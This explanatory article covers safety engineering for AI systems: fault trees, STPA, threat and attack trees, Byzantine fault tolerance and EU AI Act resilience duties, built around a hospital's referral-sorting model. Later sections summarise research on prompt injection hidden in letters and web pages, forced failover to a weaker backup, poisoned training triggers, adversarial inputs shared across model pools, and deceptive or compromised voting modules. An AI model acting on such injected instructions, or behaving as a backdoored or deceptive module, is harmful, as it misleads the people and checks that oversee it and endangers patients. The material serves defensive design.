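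FMEA depends on somebody foreseeing how each part will fail. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a Boeing 777 that suddenly pitched upwards after leaving Perth in 2005. An acceleration sensor had failed. It had a backup, but the designers had assumed that a failed sensor would always put out zero volts. This one put out a high voltage, which the computer handled incorrectly. FMEA also examines one part at a time, so it easily misses harm that requires two failures at once.

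### From the harm back to the parts

A fault tree works in the opposite direction. It has the harm at the top, and engineers work down through its possible causes until they reach events they don't need to break down further. Kang explains the two kinds of connection in *Requirements and Risks II*, a machine learning course at Carnegie Mellon University. An OR gate means any one of the events below it is enough to cause the event above, while an AND gate means all of them must happen.

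The hospital's fault tree has an OR gate at the top because an urgent patient waits too long if the letter gets no urgency level in time or gets one that is too low. If the hospital has a standby model, the first branch has an AND gate under it, because that failure then happens only if the main model stops and the standby fails to take over.

A cut set is a group of events that together guarantee the harm. It is minimal if the harm no longer follows when any one event is removed. A minimal cut set with one event is a single point of failure. The Boeing 737 MAX had one, because a fault in a single sensor could make its MCAS software push the aircraft's nose down. Two fatal crashes followed, which Bloomfield and Rushby call an egregious example of poor hazard analysis.

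According to Kang, engineers can improve a design by removing a cut set or by making it larger. In a lane-keeping system, for instance, adding an infrared sensor as a backup to the existing sensor adds a second event to the cut set, because both sensors must fail before the car stops detecting the lane markings.

A shared cause, such as a power cut in a data centre that runs both of the hospital's models, remains a single-event cut set no matter how many backups there are.

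### The hospital's calculation

All the figures in this example are invented. Ten of the hospital's 300 letters a day are urgent, and the main model is down 0.5 per cent of the time. Outages therefore affect

10 × 365 × 0.005 ≈ 18 urgent letters a year.

The hospital considers putting a second provider's model on standby. A tenth of the main model's downtime comes from causes that also stop the standby (β = 0.1), and the switch succeeds in 95 per cent of the other cases (a coverage of 0.95). When the main model is working, it gives 2 per cent of urgent letters a level that is too low. With the standby in place, the tree has four minimal cut sets:

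| What has to happen | Late urgent patients a year |
|---|---|
| A shared cause stops both models | 1.8 |
| The main model stops and the switch fails | 0.8 |
| Both models stop for separate reasons | 0.1 |
| The model misreads the letter | 73 |

The standby reduces outage delays from 18 a year to about three, but it doesn't reduce the 73 misread letters, so the total number of late patients falls from 91 to 76. A check that caught just over a fifth of the misread letters would help more patients than the standby.

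The two kinds of delay also differ in severity. A patient whose letter arrives during an outage usually waits a few extra hours, while a patient in the wrong queue may wait months. Outages also vary in length. Downtime of 0.5 per cent could mean 22 outages of two hours or one of 44 hours. Both patterns affect about 18 urgent letters on average, but only the 44-hour outage could delay a patient by almost two days.

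Suppose the hospital decides it can tolerate 25 late urgent patients a year. Whether it needs the standby then depends on how often the model misreads urgent letters and how much the two providers share. The table gives the total number of late patients.

| Urgent letters misread | No standby | Standby, β = 0.1 | Standby, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 91 | 76 | 83 |
| 0.5% | 37 | 21 | 28 |
| 0.1% | 22 | 6 | 13 |

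If the model misreads 2 per cent of urgent letters, no standby can bring the total down to 25. At 0.5 per cent, a standby is enough if little of the downtime affects both providers, but not if half of it does. At 0.1 per cent, the hospital meets its limit without a standby.

The hospital can't choose its model's miss rate, but it could catch some of the mistakes by sending every letter to both models and having a doctor read those on which they disagree. If this caught three quarters of the misread letters, it would be equivalent to lowering the miss rate from 2 to 0.5 per cent. With the second model also acting as the standby, about 21 patients a year would wait too long.

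Suppose the second provider costs $20,000 a year, including tests and drills, and an hour of a doctor's time costs $100. If the models disagree on 30 letters a day, a doctor needs an hour and a half each day to read them, which costs about $55,000 a year and brings the total to $75,000. Having doctors read all 300 daily letters would cost about $550,000 a year. The standby alone is cheapest, but it doesn't reduce the risk to the tolerable level, so comparing the models is the better choice.

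Expecting the comparison to catch three quarters of the misread letters is optimistic, because different models often make the same mistakes. If it caught only half, 39 patients a year would still wait too long. The hospital should test the comparison on its own letters before signing a contract.

### Who decides what is tolerable

Bloomfield and Rushby call the tolerable level of risk a social and political question that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. No calculation can show that 25 late patients are acceptable and 26 are not. Patients bear most of the risk while the hospital saves doctors' time, so managers shouldn't set the limit on their own. In Britain, a public inquiry into nuclear safety led the Health and Safety Executive to publish *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which explains how it makes such decisions.

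How tolerable people find a harm depends partly on what caused it. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a judgement that death caused by a self-driving car is 100 times less tolerable than death caused by a human driver. Patients might also find a model's mistakes less tolerable than a person's. So although the hospital should know how many urgent letters its specialists misread, it can't assume that the public will accept the same number from a model.

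The decision also depends on how many hospitals use the model. If 100 similar hospitals used it with the same 2 per cent miss rate, 7,300 urgent patients a year would wait too long. A health ministry might find that total intolerable even if each hospital considered its own 73 tolerable.

Operators should still reduce a tolerable risk if the next improvement costs almost nothing. British safety law requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Some industries translate tolerable risk levels into formal grades, called safety integrity levels, which determine how carefully engineers must build and test a protective system.

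### Harm when every part works

FMEA and fault trees normally start from failures. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to also find harm that can arise when nothing has failed.

In Leveson and Thomas's example, the Mars Polar Lander's software had to shut down the engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs also produced a signal, as expected, but the software's requirements didn't mention it. Although the sensors and the software both worked as designed, the software interpreted the signal as a landing and stopped the engines 40 metres above the surface.

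A spare sensor would have registered the same jolt, and a spare computer running the same program would have stopped the engines too. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) write in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that most software-related accidents begin this way, with a misunderstanding about what the program should do.

A car rental company on the coast of Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. Ferries carry cars with their engines off, so every one of these cars that rode a ferry disabled itself, and the ferries had to wait for tow trucks.

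STPA has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives instructions to whom and what information comes back.
3. Look for unsafe control actions. An instruction can be dangerous if it is missing, if it is given when it shouldn't be, if it comes too early or too late, or if it lasts too long or too short a time.
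4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about, and change the design to prevent it.

Suppose the hospital's software holds back doubtful letters, and a doctor reads them every weekday morning. On Friday afternoon the model marks the letter about the aching jaw as doubtful, and its best guess is that the patient should be seen within a day. The software holds the letter and the doctor reads it on Monday morning, both as planned, but by then the patient may have gone blind.

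FMEA could easily miss this delay because no part has failed. STPA catches it in the third step as an instruction that lasts too long, since the software holds the letter for longer than the patient can wait. A second model would probably mark the same letter as doubtful and send it to the same tray. The remedy is a new rule, such as requiring the software to alert the doctor on call if a held letter might belong in the most urgent queue.

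Engineers have begun to use STPA on AI. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies it to a tool in which a language model helps with safety analysis and several answers go to a vote. Voting does not prevent several of the hazards, including unlogged calls to the model, documents that come from different model versions without anyone noticing, and a report emailed before someone has resolved its errors. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives a rule for the most capable models. If a model becomes more capable than its safeguards were designed for, the system must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. The hospital could apply a similar rule whenever its provider installs a new version.

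Leveson and Thomas claim that, in every comparison made so far, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They are not neutral, and their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for the evidence. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* calls the method labour-intensive and treats cost as the main obstacle to wider use. Even so, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) report in *The Evolution of SRE at Google* that Google's reliability engineers have found STPA useful enough to adopt.

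The hospital needs STPA to complete its list of causes, but STPA doesn't estimate how often anything happens. The hospital still needs frequency estimates to rank the causes and decide whether to spend its money on Friday's letters or on a second provider.

### Estimating failures that are rare or new

Leveson and Thomas object to many of the probabilities used in risk analysis. They argue that a probability makes sense for a part that fails at random, but software and people don't. A program gives the same wrong result whenever the same conditions occur.

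This objection is weaker for the misread letters. The model may always misread the same letters, but which letters arrive depends partly on chance, so the hospital can still use a miss rate to judge what to expect. The rate holds only while the letters and the model stay much the same. A new referral form or an overnight update to the model can make it useless.

Measuring the rate of even a common mistake takes many letters. Suppose the hospital tests its model on 200 urgent letters and the model misreads four. The best estimate of the error rate is 2 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 5 per cent, or between about 20 and 180 patients a year. At the lower end, a standby with β = 0.1 would be enough. At the upper end, the hospital probably shouldn't use the model without a doctor. The hospital needs to test more than 200 letters to decide between these options.

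If a model makes no mistakes in a test on n letters, its true error rate is below 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. To show that the model misreads fewer than one urgent letter in 1,000, the hospital would need it to read 3,000 urgent letters without a mistake. The hospital receives that many in about ten months, and by then the provider may have replaced the model.

Testing is impractical for measuring the rates of rarer failures. Downer reports that American regulators require the critical parts of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours. By the same rule, a test would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years with a single machine. Manufacturers instead multiply the failure rates of redundant parts, which is valid only if the parts fail independently. Downer argues that in practice regulators rely much more on the record of earlier aircraft and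 make sure new ones resemble them.

AI has no comparable record because the models change so quickly. Estimates for new technology can also be very wrong. Leveson and Thomas mention an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected a certain malfunction once in ten million flight hours. Two of the batteries malfunctioned that way within two weeks in 2013.

When the hospital can't estimate a rate, it can still make a reasonable decision by planning for specific events, as nuclear engineers do. They choose the worst event they consider credible, such as the largest tsunami that could hit the site, and design the plant to survive it. Bloomfield and Rushby call such an event a design basis event. The hospital's list might include losing its main provider for four weeks without notice, and an update that places one disease a level too low for a week. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that such a list may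 be hard to complete for AI.

The hospital can also adopt a rule that no single fault may cause the worst harms, as civil aviation does for catastrophes. Applying this rule requires a fault tree but no probability estimates.

A break-even calculation helps when a measure has a clear price. Suppose keeping a small local model ready costs $5,000 a year. If the hospital lost its provider for four weeks without any backup, it would have to pay $28,000 for ten extra hours of doctors' time a day. The local model then pays for itself if such a loss happens more often than once in five or six years. Managers only need to know whether the rate is above or below that figure. The American government cut off access to Anthropic's models twice in 2026, though only one of the orders affected ordinary customers, so the hospital may well decide that the risk is high enough to justify the local model.

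Some measures work whatever causes the failure. Dulac and colleagues point out that a ship's designers can provide lifeboats without predicting every way it could sink. Likewise, the hospital benefits from having specialists who can take over the letters, even though nobody can list everything that might go wrong with the model. None of this covers deliberate attacks, because attackers don't strike at random.

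### When a backup makes a system less safe

In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argues that extra safeguards can cause new kinds of accident by making a system more complex. He is most worried about systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and affect each other too quickly for anyone to intervene. Dulac and colleagues recount one of his examples, the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

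An outage at AWS in October 2025 shows the same problem in software. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* explains that three copies of one program kept a database service's internet addresses up to date. Each copy ran in a different zone so that the work could continue if one zone failed. One copy became unusually slow. AWS traced the outage to a hidden bug that depended on the timing of the copies' updates. The bug left the service's address record empty, and the automatic repair didn't work. The database was down for about three hours. A single copy couldn't have conflicted with another, but it would have stopped whenever its zone failed.

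After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the American government to add guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure.

An extra component may bring down all the others. An extra guard, for example, could be working for the attackers. Downer illustrates this with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine fails on one flight in ten, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of an explosion is 1.99 per cent and the chance that both simply stop is 0.81 per cent, so the total chance of losing the aircraft is 2.8 per cent. Four engines almost never all stop together, but the chance of an explosion rises to 3.9 per cent, so two engines are safer than four. Boeing reached the same conclusion about the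 777, using much more realistic figures.

In a fault tree, each engine that could explode is another single point of failure. For the hospital, each provider that could leak patients' letters is the same kind of risk. Adding a third provider hardly reduces outages, but it adds another place where the letters could leak.

Sagan's second reason is that people neglect a duty they share with others. Suppose one doctor who checks the model's levels catches 80 per cent of its mistakes. Two doctors who work just as carefully and independently would catch 96 per cent. If each relies on the other and catches only half, together they catch 75 per cent, which is less than one careful doctor would catch alone. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Don Norman (2004) suspects that this happened with NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, but it crashed because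 of switches that someone had apparently installed upside down. Norman doesn't offer direct evidence that the reviewers were careless, and the mistake may have been hard to see.

The third reason is that people take bigger risks when they have a backup. The hospital, for example, might let its model sort cancer referrals. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints passages in which Sagan explains the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger this way. Engineers feared that cold weather would stiffen a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets. Four managers at the company that made the booster first supported a delay. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that a second seal sat behind the first, but the cold stiffened both seals.

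Others blame the Challenger launch on political pressure or on habits within NASA that had made known dangers seem normal, so the case doesn't prove Sagan's point. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a security system with a growing number of guards in *How a System Backfires*. The results supported two of Sagan's three reasons. Failures that spread to every guard could make extra guards counterproductive, and neglected duties made this worse. Bolder behaviour alone did not make the system backfire. But a simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions, and nobody has measured how strongly these effects act on people who work with AI.

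The hospital can deal with much of this by adding the backup's own failures to the fault tree. Suppose the program that switches between the two models stops all letters 0.1 per cent of the time. That delays almost four urgent patients a year, so the standby prevents 12 delays instead of 15 or 16. If the program were down about 0.4 per cent of the time, almost as often as the main model, the standby would prevent no delays. A short, well-tested program should be down much less often than that.

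Dulac and colleagues accept most of what Perrow says about redundancy, which they count among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. But they argue that Perrow's conclusion that accidents in complex systems are inevitable ignores other remedies, such as removing a hazard, simplifying the design or separating its parts. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far apart, so that a controller has time to correct a mistake before it causes an accident.

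Downer is less critical of redundancy. Airliners rely heavily on it and are generally as safe as regulators predict, although Downer attributes much of this to long experience with similar designs.

The hospital can also remove part of its hazard. Suppose family doctors mark 20 letters a day as urgent, including seven of the ten that are truly urgent. If a hospital doctor reads these letters on arrival, neither a misreading by the model nor an outage can delay them. The number of late patients falls from 91 to 27 a year, assuming the doctor sorts the letters correctly. Adding a standby for the remaining letters lowers it to 23, within the limit of 25. Reading 20 letters takes an hour a day, so the two measures together cost about $57,000 a year, compared with $75,000 for comparing two models on every letter.

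Family doctors may also adapt by marking more letters once they learn that a marked letter skips the queue. If they marked 60 a day, reading them would take three hours a day and cost about $110,000 a year, and comparing the models would again be the cheaper option.

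## When an attacker targets the system or its backup

Suppose the hospital's model misreads one letter in a thousand. If the errors happen by chance, each patient runs a small risk. But an attacker who discovers a wording that the model misreads can put it in every letter, and then both the model and a second copy of it fail every time.

According to Littlewood and Strigini's *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (2004), the main objection to trusting redundancy for security is that whoever can defeat one copy of a defence can defeat two. Multiplying the copies' failure rates is already misleading for accidental software faults, and it is more misleading under attack because the attacker looks for the weakness that the copies share.

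Littlewood and Strigini still defend the use of probability. An attack is deliberate, but the hospital doesn't know when it will come or what form it will take. Past data may help forecast vandalism by large crowds, but it is little help in forecasting a single attack by a hostile government. Even rough probabilities can show that one design is better than another under a wide range of assumptions.

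### From assets to attack paths

Threat analysis starts with what somebody might want to achieve. It has six steps:

1. List the assets, such as the appointment queue, the patients' letters and the sorting service itself.
2. List the possible attackers and their abilities. A patient may want an earlier appointment, and a criminal gang may want a ransom.
3. Find the entry points, including the text of the letters, staff passwords and software updates.
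4. Trace the paths that lead from an entry point to an asset.
5. Judge how feasible each path is, given the time, skill and access it requires.
6. Estimate the impact, and start with the paths that are both feasible and harmful.

An attack tree sets out the fourth step. It looks like a fault tree but has the attacker's goal at the top. Suppose a gang wants to stop the hospital's sorting for a day. The table lists four ways to do this, with invented figures for how many days of work each would take.

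| Way to stop the sorting | No backup | Second provider on standby | Standby with its own password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload the models | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Steal the passwords to the models' accounts | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Disable the booking software | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Cut the hospital's internet connection | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Easiest attack | 5 | 5 | 10 |

A fault tree adds up the probabilities of its branches, but an attacker needs only the easiest branch. With a standby, the gang has to overload two models instead of one, which doubles the work. The standby does not make the easiest attack any harder, because one administrator's password opens both accounts. If both accounts also required a physical security key, stealing access to each might take 25 days. The booking software would then be the easiest target. Adding models would not protect it, so the hospital would need a way for doctors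 to read the letters without that software.

Effort is only a rough guide, although Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini also model it when they compare designs in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*. The ten-day figure assumes that the second password is as hard to steal as the first. If the same trick works again on the same administrator, the second theft takes almost no extra time. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, therefore recommend that each duplicate computer have different software, operating systems, main passwords and administrators.

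### Attacks that use the backup

An overload can spread from the main model to the backup. If the gang floods the hospital's inbox with fake letters, the hospital's software forwards them to whichever model is active. Once the main model reaches its limit, the software switches to the backup and sends the remaining letters there. A backup that accepts 15 requests a minute would need more than three hours to work through 3,000 fake letters, and a retry storm could add more requests. The defence should sit in front of both models, where the hospital can accept letters only from registered practices and limit how many each may send per hour.

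An attacker who wants a wrong answer may force a switch to the backup because it is easier to mislead. To do this, the attacker only has to make the main model look broken. Castro and Liskov describe such an attack on earlier systems of duplicate computers. The attacker delays messages to and from healthy computers until the system classes them as faulty and excludes them, which is generally easier than taking control of one. The hospital's 30-second time limit makes a similar attack possible.

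The backup therefore needs the same safeguards as the main model. If the hospital runs its filters in its own software, every letter passes through them whichever model reads it. Staff should also get an alert whenever the system switches models. If the backup remains easier to mislead, the hospital can give it less authority, for instance by having a doctor confirm each of its moves into the most urgent queue.

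An intruder who steals an administrator's password can delete or encrypt every backup the administrator can reach, however many there are. The hospital should use separate accounts for its backups and keep a copy of its local model's weights, its prompts and its settings on a disk disconnected from the network.

An offline copy helps only if it is clean. If someone tampered with the model before the hospital copied it, restoring the copy also restores the tampering. Keeping several dated copies makes it more likely that one predates the attack. If the developer has separately published a fingerprint, a short number computed from the original file, the hospital can also check that its own file produces the same number. This check reveals changes made after the fingerprint was computed, but not a hidden trigger that the model had already learned from poisoned training data.

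Inspecting a model for such a trigger is unreliable. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) reports on a 2023 competition to recover triggers planted in small models. The best method found inputs that produced the planted output almost every time, but on a scale from 0 to 1, their resemblance to the real triggers was only 0.17, compared with 0.14 for random guesses. The competitors also knew which outputs to look for, which a hospital wouldn't. Getting the backup from a developer with different training data is safer, because one poisoned data set is then less likely to affect both models.

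### When a component sends conflicting messages

An attacker who controls a component can make it send different messages to different parts of the system. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, after a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. In the paper, generals around a besieged city must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them may be traitors. A Byzantine fault can also be accidental. For example, a faulty sensor may send a weak signal, which one computer reads as 0 and another as 1.

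A method for reaching agreement must ensure that all honest receivers end up with the same value and that, if the sender is honest, this is the value it sent.

Three participants cannot meet both conditions if one of them may send false messages. Suppose computer A assigns an urgency level and sends it to computers B and C, which then pass on to each other what they received. B gets "within a day" from A, but C reports that A sent "within a year". B can't determine whether C misreported A's message or A sent two different levels.

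If C is the liar, A is honest and B must use A's level, "within a day". B can receive the same messages when A is the liar, and it can't tell the two cases apart, so it must use A's level then too. By the same reasoning, C must use whatever level A sends it. So if A lies by sending "within a day" to B and "within a year" to C, the two honest computers use different levels.

Adding a fourth computer, D, makes the problem solvable. A sends a level to the other three, which exchange what they received, and each takes the majority of its three values. If D sends false values, B and C still each have two copies of A's true level. If A sends false values, B, C and D still relay them accurately, so all three end up with the same values and reach the same result. They need a fixed default, such as "ask a doctor", in case all three values differ.

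In general, tolerating f liars takes at least 3f + 1 participants. Lamport and colleagues prove this by reducing larger groups to the case of three. Suppose some method let 3f participants tolerate f liars. Three computers could then use it by each acting as f participants. If one computer lied, it would control only f participants, so the method would still work. But three computers can't tolerate one liar, so no such method exists.

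Unforgeable signatures make the problem easier. If A signs its messages, B can forward the one it received to C, and both can detect that A signed two different levels. Three computers are then enough, if they can detect when a message is missing.

Over the internet, a computer often can't tell whether a missing message is late or was never sent. Castro and Liskov show that tolerating f faulty computers then requires at least 3f + 1 in total, even with signatures. With four computers, the service must be able to continue after three replies, in case the fourth is down. But the fourth may only be slow, and an attacker may control one of the three that replied. The two correct replies still outnumber the false one. With only three computers, the service would have to continue after two replies, and one correct reply can't outvote a false one.

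### Byzantine fault tolerance for AI

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose running critical AI systems as 3f + 1 parallel modules. To tolerate one faulty or deceptive module, four would process the same input, and the system would act only if three agreed. The modules should differ in design, training data and hardware. The proposal comes without an experiment, and deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that tolerating one fault can take four times the computation.

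The hospital may not need four models. The 3f + 1 requirement applies when several computers must agree and none of them can be trusted to collect the votes. If trustworthy booking software collects the votes, three models are enough, because two correct models can outvote one that gives a false answer, as long as they choose the same level. In this cheaper design, however, an attacker who controls the booking software controls the result.

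Castro and Liskov require duplicate computers to be deterministic, so that all healthy ones give the same answer, but honest models often choose different levels. If two honest models choose "within a week" and "within a month", a compromised third can cast the deciding vote for either.

Using AI agents to negotiate an agreement adds another weakness. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), a single Byzantine agent was enough to make consensus collapse among small open-weight models. Most of the groups that failed never reached a decision, rather than settling on a corrupted value. The hospital can avoid this by letting ordinary code count the votes. It should also be wary of deVadoss and Artzt's suggestion to give confident models more weight, since a compromised model can report false confidence, as *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) points out.

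The most serious problem is that the guarantee holds only if no more than f modules are faulty, whatever the cause, so one design flaw that affects more than f modules breaks it. deVadoss and Artzt admit this, and add that modules with the same flawed objective could consistently agree on a bad decision. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that the number of compromised modules can also grow while the system is running, for example when a poisoned component takes effect.

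He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, extend the theory to models that follow the voting rules and still approve something wrong. Besides the f models that an attacker may control, they allow for e honest models that endorse the same wrong answer and u honest models that give no usable support to the right one. A wrong answer can then collect f + e votes, so the system must require more than that. The right answer can count on only N − f − u of the N votes, so the system can't require more than that. Both conditions can hold only if

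N > 2f + e + u.

Suppose one model is compromised, two honest ones share a mistake, and one honest model may give no usable answer. The wrong level then gets three votes, which is enough for a system of four models with a threshold of three, but not for one of six models with a threshold of four. He and Yu propose estimating e and u from test data. But if the test data contains only ordinary letters, the estimate of e may be far too low for letters that an attacker has written to mislead several models at once.

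Majority voting can also be the wrong rule. In one of deVadoss and Artzt's examples, four of a car's five modules classify an object on the road as a plastic bag and one classifies it as a person, so the car drives on. They present this as a success because the object is a bag. If it were a person, the same vote would be fatal. Braking whenever any module detects a person would be safer, but an attacker who compromised one module could then stop the car at will.

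### Inputs that mislead several models

How easily one input can mislead several models depends partly on their training. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) measured how many different manipulated inputs it took to get a harmful answer from every model in a pool. They measured again after training the models on answers from DeepSeek-R1 and then on answers from Claude Opus 4.6.

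| Average number of inputs needed | Six models | Eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 3.26 | 5.41 |
| After training on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 3.07 | 4.07 |
| After further training on Claude's answers | 1.73 | 3.82 |

Six models can tolerate one Byzantine fault, but not two. If three inputs can compromise all six, at least one input must compromise two or more models, which exceeds that limit. The attacks used full access to the models' weights, so hosted models should be harder to compromise.

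Testing each model separately can miss much of this shared weakness. In a pool of ten small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, the models' average individual robustness fell by 5.3 per cent, while the number of inputs needed to compromise 85 per cent of the pool fell by 15 per cent. The hospital should therefore ask whether its backup was trained on the main model's answers, or whether both were trained on a third model's. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) warns that different prompts or roles may not remove the weaknesses that copies of one model share.

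Mixed committees resist some manipulation. Maloyan tested models that grade other models' answers, using inputs designed to change the grade. The strongest attack succeeded in 73.8 per cent of cases against a small open-weight model, Gemma 3 4B. Its success rate fell to 39.4 per cent against a mixed committee of three models, 26.8 per cent against five and 19.3 per cent against seven. In preliminary tests, the benefit was much smaller when all the members came from one model family.

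The committee adds less protection than the comparison with Gemma suggests. Against Claude 3 Opus alone, the same attack succeeded in 42.9 per cent of cases, a rate statistically indistinguishable from that against the committee of three. A hospital that could afford only three models might do as well with one robust model. A committee of seven did clearly better, but about one attack in five still succeeded.

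Maloyan suggests that committees help because an attack tailored to one model only partly transfers to others. Between open-weight models, 50.5 to 62.6 per cent of attacks transferred. This advantage could shrink if an attacker tailored the input to the whole committee, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues did with their pools. The hospital can make that harder by keeping the committee's membership and individual votes private, and by limiting how many letters one sender can submit.

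A voting rule that gives each letter the most urgent level any model chooses protects patients from a missed diagnosis, but it also lets a patient jump the queue by misleading just one model. When the models disagree, the hospital could send the letter to a doctor, who can check it against the patient's record.

Repeated checks have also failed. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. They added two checks on what the agent's screen-reading model reported. One compared the report with the underlying structure of the web page, and the other asked an independent model to confirm it. Manipulated content got past both. The independent check failed even at a setting so strict that it raised many false alarms.

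A different defence in the same study worked better. One model wrote the complete plan before the agent saw any web page, so text on a page couldn't add new actions to it. Manipulated content could still make the agent follow the wrong branch of the plan. With this defence, agents using the strongest models kept at most 57 per cent of their usual performance.

The hospital can apply the same principle much more easily, because its model only has to choose one of five levels. If the booking software accepts only that choice from the model, an instruction hidden in a letter may move that patient to another queue, but it can't cancel other patients' appointments or open their records.

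## What EU law and safety standards require

In the European Union, the AI Act will restrict the hospital's freedom to decide whether it wants a backup for systems the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives safety components in transport and software that sorts job applications as examples. The referral sorter may well be high-risk too, because the Act covers systems for emergency patient triage and many medical devices that contain AI, but a chatbot that tells patients about visiting hours isn't.

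### Resilience is the duty and redundancy one means

The main duty is in paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 15*, which requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Under the same paragraph, providers "may" make a system robust through technical redundancy, such as a backup or a fail-safe plan.

A provider therefore has to achieve resilience but may choose how. If it can make a fault harmless by simplifying the design, it doesn't need a backup. Having a backup doesn't prove compliance either. The hospital's standby model would prevent most delays from outages, but 73 urgent letters a year would still be misread.

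Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret the Act's phrase "as resilient as possible" in light of its other articles. Article 8 ties the requirements to a system's purpose and the state of the art. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks continuously and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, not to zero. The Act therefore doesn't require every possible backup, and the right level of resilience differs between systems and changes over time.

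Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* compares Article 9 to British safety law's principle of reducing risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Under that principle, a provider would keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one was grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Teichmann notes that the Act sets no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias or loss of privacy. It also sets none for late patients, so the hospital would have to justify its own limit of 25 a year.

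Paragraph 5 covers deliberate attacks and requires systems only to be resilient, not "as resilient as possible". Nolte and colleagues suggest that the standard is slightly lower because a provider has less control over attackers than over its own mistakes. In practice, the same defence often helps meet both paragraphs' requirements. For example, a limit on letters per sender stops a flood of letters from either a clinic's faulty software or a criminal gang.

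artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 75* reproduces the passage that explains fail-safe plans. It gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts a system when certain anomalies appear or when the system leaves set boundaries. Recitals explain the law and do not bind anyone by themselves. The example suits referral letters, which a doctor can take over, but a ventilator has to be fail-operational. The provider's risk analysis under Article 9 has to establish which kind of system it is dealing with.

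### When the duties begin

The duties for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the EU postponed them with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union.

| Kind of high-risk system | Example | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | Recruitment, emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
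| Products under the safety laws in Annex I | Medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market by then has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A system intended for public authorities, such as public hospitals, has to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, and replacing its model might mean it has to comply sooner.

The new regulation also lets the Commission limit some duties, including those in Articles 9 and 15, for products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well. The main regime no longer covers machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028.

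Legislators gave the lack of technical standards as one reason for the delay. A harmonised standard translates a legal duty into technical requirements. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the law.

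According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had completed one harmonised standard, on quality management. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286:2026.

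The standards that matter most for backups are still drafts. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists risk management among the standards in development. The *AI trustworthiness framework* from DIN, the German standards body, lists a draft on accuracy and robustness, while StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives accuracy a separate part, so the committee seems to be rearranging the series. Until the robustness standard is ready, each provider has to work out what "as resilient as possible" means.

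On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Transparency matters here because the drafting committees will in effect decide how much redundancy is enough.

### What the provider and the deployer each do

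Spain's supervisory agency for AI, AESIA (2025), divides the work between the provider and the deployer in a non-binding guide to robustness. The provider develops a system or puts its name on it, and the deployer uses it.

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before a failure | Builds in redundancy and copies data, models and logs | Learns which backups and fail-safe plans exist |
| Noticing a failure | Makes the system send alerts, and shut down if nobody responds in time | Watches the accuracy figures and reports errors to the provider |
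| After a failure | Supplies tools to restore the data and the model | Has trained staff who can carry out the provider's plan |

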